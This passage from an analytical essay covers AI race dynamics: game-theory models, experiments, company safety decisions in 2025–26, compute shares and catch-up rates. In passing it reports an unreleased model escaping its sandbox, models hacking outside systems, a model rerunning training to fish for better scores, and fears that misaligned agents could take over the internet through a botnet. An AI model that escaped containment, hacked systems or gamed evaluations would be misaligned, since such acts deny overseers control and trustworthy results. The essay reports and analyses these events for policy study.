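| 20% a year | 6.7 | 4.0 | Pacing or racing |
| 40% a year | 6.7 | 2.2 | Pacing |

Between the limits, the companies are in an assurance game. One way to sustain pacing is for each company to pace itself as long as the other always has, and to race forever after any breach. The threat to race is believable because racing is also an equilibrium.

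Greater danger therefore makes restraint more likely in this model, but not in Tan's. Faster safety research also makes restraint more likely, because the companies then lose less growth by pacing. If *g* rose from one half to 0.8, the two limits would fall from 10 and 30 percent to 4 and 12 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers use part of any gain in safety to move faster.

But companies that start too far above the threshold will not slow down, because the models they already use remain dangerous while they pause to let safety research catch up. At a hazard of 20 percent, pausing is better than racing only if the catch-up takes less than about two years. If it takes longer, both companies keep racing, even though they would have preferred to pace from the start. If making the risk very small takes many years, as the AI Futures Project expects, real developers may be past the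 point where self-interest would stop them.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies know where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, so a developer that thinks it is pacing might appear to its rival to be racing.

### Why hidden capabilities undermine pacing

Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice at once that they have sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before each company can see what the other has built. A company that secretly races during the delay gains a lead that its rival can never close, even at full speed. The lead brings extra profits until a disaster happens. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

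With the numbers above, pacing at a hazard of 12 percent a year is possible with a delay of up to about eight months. At 20 percent, it is possible with a delay of more than three and a half years, because a race is so much worse for both sides. Above 30 percent, it is possible with any delay, and below 10 percent, it is impossible even with a very short one. Any delay also keeps joint racing possible at every level of danger, so high risk no longer guarantees restraint.

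Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal progress. But in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. Each team in that model chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot use what it knows to reward a rival's restraint or punish a breach.

### Models between the two

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose once between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, with less spending on reducing risk. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI, so restraint cannot prevent it but can make it less dangerous. If the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk of accelerating, both countries accelerate. If the risk is larger, joint restraint becomes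 more stable and the prisoner's dilemma can turn into an assurance game, although the countries may still accelerate.

Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, a player should take its rival's acceleration for granted. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can still slow down in the middle of a race, so the disagreement is partly about whether real rivals can too. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds existential risk that accumulates over time to a model of the race and concludes that this risk could create conditions for cooperation.

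In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. Supporters of a race assume that such a system could defeat a superpower's army, but a system that powerful would also threaten the country that built it if people lost control of it. It would give that country such a large military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when loss of control is most likely. And a rival that understood the stakes might attack before the system was finished.

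In the opening example's terms, Katzke and Futerman argue that a larger prize comes with a larger *D*. This does not defeat Tan's argument, in which *D* cancels however large it is. Katzke and Futerman's case also requires each country to know that the other is holding back. They propose inspections, and argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. That may be true of a secret government laboratory, but frontier developers use similar chips and data centers both to serve customers and to build stronger models.

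### Four outcomes in one model

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show how one model can produce several of these results. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. In the model, each of two countries either pauses for maximum safety or races. If a racing country wins, the model assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses loses speed but can still win.

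The table applies their formulas to a contest where the loser gets nothing and luck plays only a small part. It measures the loss from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely.

| Outcome | What the countries do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Level countries, loss below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Level countries, loss between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Level countries, loss above 8.9 |
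| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader would win an even contest 88% of the time, loss between 1.4 and 3.6 |

For evenly matched countries, the three ranges are the same as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Subversion can occur only if one country has a clear lead. The leader can then be careful, because it is likely to win even if it pauses. But if the leader pauses, the follower can raise its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing.

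The loss does not cancel here because a country that pauses can still win. If two evenly matched countries compete and only one pauses, that country wins 18 percent of the time, and then there is no catastrophe. If it had no chance of winning, the loss would cancel as in Tan's model, and racing would be the best reply to a racing rival however large the loss. The Safe Harmony result between evenly matched rivals therefore depends on the pausing country having a real chance of winning. A country might doubt that it has one, especially if its rival had cut far more corners than the model allows.

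Roussel and colleagues also argue that countries are becoming more willing to pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that people consider losing control worse than they used to. These show concern, but not that any government considers the harm from losing control more than 1.6 times as large as the prize.

### Experiments with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people recruited online behave in a simple race between two rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead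 at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

Playing Unsafe also created a risk that the winner would lose everything in a setback. A winner who had always played Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

In a comparison planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups in how often people chose Unsafe. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured before the game, did not predict their choices either.

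The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even in the 90 percent group, that choice brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback. A player who makes it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe and sharing the prize.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both had played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. But this result was barely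 statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another, and after a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated odds rose with a lead instead. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn that the results do not show cause and effect.

The experiment cannot settle whether a shared loss cancels out, because a setback hurt only the winner and left the loser completely safe. The risk is also personal to the player that skips safety in the earlier model *To regulate or not* (2019). The setback is closer to Tan's liability than to Tan's catastrophe, so the lack of a difference between 60 and 90 percent weakly suggests that a larger penalty may not deter people if they can win with a single careless step. Participants tended to answer an Unsafe choice with another, which supports the idea that rivals react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh rely on this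 idea, but Tan leaves it out.

### Experiments with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the two-player game with seven AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. People had chosen Unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it in 17 percent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people, at 54 percent, and three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

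People and models can behave differently even when their averages are similar. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next choice, but nothing the researchers measured predicted GPT-5.4-nano's next choice well. Most models also stuck to a few patterns of play, while people used all 11 that the researchers identified.

The instructions affected the models' choices much more than they should have if the models had fixed attitudes to risk. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time in races with three, four and five players, so there is no clear sign that more rivals make it less careful. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the test did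 not isolate the effect of the number of rivals.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension most thoroughly on an eighth, much smaller model, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time. None of the models was among the strongest of December 2026, and again nobody shared the harm. The results are a reason not to substitute AI models for people in studies of races, but they are little evidence of what companies or governments would do.

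### What would settle the disagreement

The models differ mainly in whether a player that holds back makes its rival more likely to hold back too. In the opening example, let *q* be the chance that B waits if A waits. Waiting is then worth 40*q* − 0.1*D*(1 − *q*) to A, and going first is still worth 90 − 0.1*D*. Waiting is better if

*q* > 90 / (40 + 0.1*D*).

When *D* is 1,000, A should wait if it thinks B is more than 64 percent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to about 17 percent when *D* is 5,000 and to less than 1 percent when *D* is 100,000. The loss cancels completely only when *q* is zero. If the catastrophe is large enough, even a small chance that the rival will respond is a reason to wait.

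That weakens Tan's conclusion for the worst catastrophes, but only if the people who decide count the whole loss. A company that cares only about profit can lose no more than its own future profits, even if everyone dies. If that puts *D* below 500 for the company, it will go first even when certain that its rival would wait.

The most direct test of whether rivals respond would be for one frontier developer to slow down visibly, for a reason that did not apply to its competitors. A general chip shortage would not count, because it would slow everyone. Outside evaluators would need access to the competitors' unreleased models before and after the slowdown, since a company can delay a release and keep training. If the competitors also slowed down, it would be wrong to assume that they would deploy regardless of what the first developer did.

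If they kept going, that assumption might be right, or they might be stuck in a race that all of them would prefer to leave. An enforceable agreement with inspections could help distinguish these cases. Companies that raced only because they distrusted each other would have reason to join and comply, while companies that preferred to race even if everyone else held back would refuse or try to cheat.

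## How AI companies have acted under competition

The race models differ on how rivals respond to danger and to each other, and companies' behavior in 2025 and 2026 provides a partial check. If competition makes developers trade safety for speed, they should test less, weaken their safety commitments and bring releases forward when a rival releases a strong model. A developer that repeatedly gave up something valuable for safety while its rivals carried on would be evidence against this. Gestures that sacrifice little are weak evidence, because a company that cared only about winning could make them too.

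A developer may show some restraint even in a fierce race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so a developer that is three months ahead may accept a six-week delay and still expect to win. Accepting a delay longer than its lead would be much stronger evidence that it puts safety ahead of winning.

Outsiders see only part of how AI companies act under competition. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found almost none that acknowledged racing at the expense of safety as a risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out several frontier developers that were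 not listed at the time, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it.

### Safety commitments with exceptions

Frontier developers set out their if-then commitments in documents called safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its own, the Preparedness Framework. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

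The reasoning behind such a clause is that a second unsafe model adds little danger once the first is in use. Suppose a rival's model creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster, and a similar model from OpenAI would raise it to 11 percent. OpenAI could truthfully say it added only one percentage point. But if every framework contained the same exception, one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival reduces this effect but does not remove it.

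Other developers made similar exceptions. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, and Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to restrict itself alone while competitors continued. This is strong evidence that competition leads companies to weaken safety commitments, because an executive gave it as a reason for doing so.

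In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after an unreleased model, Astra, came close to the highest threshold for hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Loosening that threshold just as a model reached it would support the theory that competition leads companies to weaken their safety rules, while removing the exception for rivals would be evidence against it.

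### Faster releases and warnings from staff

In January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Three months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Competition and automation could both explain the shorter testing period, since a company under pressure has more reason to automate its tests.

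Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Frequent releases are consistent with a race, but they are not evidence that Google tested any of the models less. AI now does much of the work of building new models, which would shorten the time between releases even without a rival. A better measure of the effect of competition would be how many days of safety testing each model received, before and after a competitor's launch.

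Accounts from inside the companies describe the conflict between speed and safety more directly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

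Some employees quit and criticized the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

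Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

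People who resign in protest are not a representative sample, but they have seen evidence that is unavailable to outsiders. Their accounts support the claim that the companies take risks some of their own experts reject. It is less clear that competition is the cause, since overconfidence or poor management could lead to the same decisions.

### OpenAI's pause

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a slowdown of its own, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The company later said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, putting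 itself at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

OpenAI's new monitoring also uses extra compute, which Constantin puts at about 20 percent. If all of OpenAI's work were monitored this way, the same chips would do about 17 percent less of it. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, research would slow by about 9 percent. A company that cared only about speed would avoid this slowdown if it could.

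But the pause did not keep Astra off the market for long. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By September 11 OpenAI had launched it with stronger safeguards. The incident may also have made carelessness more likely to bring OpenAI lawsuits, new rules or lost customers, so even a company interested only in profit might have paused.

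### The call to pace the frontier

Many people who build frontier models want a way to slow down together. By July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). A day later it had more than 1,200 signatures (MediaPost, *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry*, 2026). The signers include Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

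The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but not to impose a slowdown now. This description of the pressure supports the theory that AI developers are caught in a race. The call for coordination is consistent with that theory, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint rush.

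In September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

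Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the essay, as Karpf notes. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause with rival companies. In November, OpenAI proposed shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking AI past each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI did not specify the exact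 thresholds.

A company gives up nothing by supporting a joint rule until the rule exists. Statements of support can still help if the rivals are in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, and if they believe each other.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of Amodei's plan, without waiting for others. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting a similar program with four outside groups, including METR. This fits Amodei's claim that companies copy each other's good practices, although the Hugging Face incident and pressure from the White House could also explain OpenAI's decision. Giving evaluators access is also easier to copy than a delay because it slows a developer much less.

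### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that frontier developers should set up:

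1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

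The accord is voluntary. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it will not slow the race. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

Signing required little of the companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that they had already adopted several of the practices. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". It could still reduce the pressure to race a little, because a company that pays for audits falls less far behind if its competitors pay for them too. But under the four layers, auditors report to each company's own board. Rivals would trust each other more if they could also see the findings.

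### Anthropic's delay

The strongest evidence against the theory that AI companies are racing each other came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pause (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

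Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up almost half of a three-month gap. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley says the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

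The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and its rivals have not stopped. A delay can therefore set one company back significantly while doing little to slow the field. The estimate does not count what Anthropic may gain from better security and alignment, which were the purpose of the delay.

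Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the one he wants for every company. This fits race theory, which predicts that a company will accept stricter limits under a common rule than it will adopt alone. But Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei may have proposed a high number to leave room for compromise.

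### Concern, publicity, advantage or cost

Companies may slow down for several reasons at once, but each reason should leave different traces.

| Reason for slowing down | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern | The company accepts costs that outsiders cannot see, and holds back even when it is losing ground |
| Publicity | It prefers cheap, visible steps and drops them when attention fades |
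| Commercial advantage | It supports rules that hurt its rivals more, or that preserve its lead |
| Shortage of compute | It pauses training when chips are scarce and resumes when more arrive |

A shortage of compute may explain some of OpenAI's interest in a joint pause. Around the time Altman raised the idea in September, heavy use of Astra forced OpenAI to stop accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui. A company short of compute loses less by pausing research, because it can use the chips to serve customers. But demand for Astra cannot explain the August pause, because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

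A commercial motive explains Anthropic's call for common rules better than it explains the delay. A rule that slowed everyone could have protected Anthropic's lead while it prepared for the share sale that Karpf points to, whereas delaying alone gives up some of that lead. If OpenAI was behind, its support for common rules is also hard to explain as an attempt to preserve a lead, although a company that is behind might hope to catch up during a slowdown.

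Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little or that a reputation for safety would attract customers, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of either. OpenAI postponed its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The postponement spares it some pressure from public shareholders, but private investors also expect a return.

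A company can be sincerely concerned about safety and still have an unsafe strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by trying to lead on both safety and capability, Anthropic encourages rivals to race on both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and points out that a company can set an example from second place.

Anthropic's motives will be easier to judge in January. If it has not met its new security and alignment standards by then and a rival has released a better model, it will have to choose between extending the delay and starting training anyway.

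## Does more compute buy a lasting lead?

A difference of six weeks matters to Anthropic because its rivals are only a few months away. Fears about racing and concentrated power usually assume a much more valuable lead. For a lead to be that valuable, more compute has to produce better models, those models have to stay ahead, and their owner has to turn them into military or economic power before anyone catches up.

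### Who has the compute

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
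| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI has disclosed that the electric power its data centers can draw rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. For other companies, Epoch AI relies more on financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. Its estimates for Google and Meta have wide ranges because neither company reveals how it divides its chips between AI research and its other businesses.

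OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of this compute. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do. According to *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI produces these figures by dividing chip makers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures and press reports. The figures leave out chips smuggled into China.

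Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, using Epoch AI's data, report that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. China had about 15 percent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Both shares cover only known clusters, which made up 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and China has become more secretive about its clusters. The shares are also based on where chips are located rather than who uses them.

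Developers rarely publish what a training run costs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost from how many chips a run used and for how long, counting only that share of the chips' useful life, plus electricity. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, which is small next to a developer's whole budget. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget of around $17 billion. About half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training. If spending divided the same way, a $500 million run would have been about 6 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute that year. Much of the rest pays for experiments, including ones that fail, and a follower that already knows what works can skip many of them.

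### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. It takes the best open model's score and checks how long ago a closed model first reached it. The general figures below use its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. All four figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Published | What Epoch AI tested | Gap |
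|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking and other cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The two later figures cover narrower skills, so they do not show that the overall gap has grown to seven months. Developers can also train for well-known public tests, which could make followers look closer than they are.

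These figures also roughly indicate the gap between the United States and China, because the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI's October comparison used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The actual gap may differ, since developers in both countries may have stronger unreleased models. A gap of four to seven months fits Anthropic's statement in May that the American lead was "at least several months". It is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped tighter export controls could secure.

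As progress speeds up, the same lag in months can mean a larger gap in capability. A model four months behind the leader has about two-thirds of the leader's time horizon if horizons double every seven months, but less than half if they double every 3.6 months. Followers also have to improve faster just to stay four months behind.

The lead among American developers changed hands within weeks in the autumn of 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on one index on October 28, when only selected users had access to it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By November 18, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the first two places. They also top Epoch AI's index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

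OpenAI had almost 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, OpenAI should have progressed about 21 percent faster if both companies spent the same share of their compute on research. OpenAI had no clear lead a year later, although Anthropic had also secured more compute by then. The three leading developers in the autumn were also the three with the most compute. A lot of compute seems to be necessary to be among the leaders, but it has not been enough to keep any one developer ahead of the others.

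### How followers catch up

Followers can read what leaders publish. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This gives them some of the results of the leader's research without having to repeat its failed experiments. A leader can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or not releasing its best model.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A follower therefore needs far less compute to reach a given level than the leader did, though it needs more to get ahead.

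Catching up on tests matters little if nobody uses the followers' models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that in January 2025 "no one actually used" DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. By August 2026, they judged that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### Does AI that does research widen the gap?

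A leader might keep its lead if its AI did the research, because a better model would then build the next one faster. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Its measure builds on Epoch AI's list of more than 60 research tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how much AI automates it.

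AI can lead a task and still need people. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Even if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model could use 3,000 hours of chip time. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

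Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). People would have to check such research carefully, which would use up some of the time that AI saves. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still did not match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

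The 26 percent and the 15 percent can both be right, because AI can write code, run experiments and fix infrastructure without having good ideas of its own, and that may be enough to speed up a company whose employees have the ideas. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

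Faster research at Anthropic does not necessarily lengthen its lead, because its rivals use AI for research too. A leader's advantage depends on how much more it gains from its own model than followers gain from theirs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close to measuring this difference. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a small pilot with one task, of a kind that suits AI well.

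Making researchers faster does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments that need compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate implied about 40 times as fast. If the relationship is a power law, working 1.8 times as fast would speed up progress by 29 percent on Redwood's guess and by 12 percent on Anthropic's estimate.

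### When a six-month lead grows

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, measured in months of progress at the follower's pace. Its better AI makes its research 30 percent faster, or 5 percent for each month of lead. It therefore makes 1.3 months of progress each month, while the follower makes 1 month of progress through its own research. The follower also copies a fixed share of the remaining gap. Each month,

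new lead = old lead × (1 + 0.05 − share copied).

| Share of the gap copied each month | Lead after one month | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.1 months | 7.6 months |
| 5% | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 8% | 5.8 months | 4.2 months |

The lead grows when the advantage from better AI is larger than the share copied, and shrinks when it is smaller. If the leader stopped publishing and kept its best models to itself, copying might fall from 8 to 3 percent, and a shrinking lead would start to grow. If better AI sped up research by only 12 percent, or 2 percent for each month of lead, the lead would shrink in all three rows.

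Suppose extra compute gives the leader another 0.4 months of progress every month, however large its lead is. With 8 percent copying, the lead grows until it levels off at about 13 months, where the follower copies as much as the leader gains. More compute can therefore produce a lasting lead even if that lead eventually stops growing. With 3 percent copying, the lead keeps growing in this calculation. These effect sizes are guesses, and real rivals would not copy at a constant rate.

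### From a better model to a stronger army

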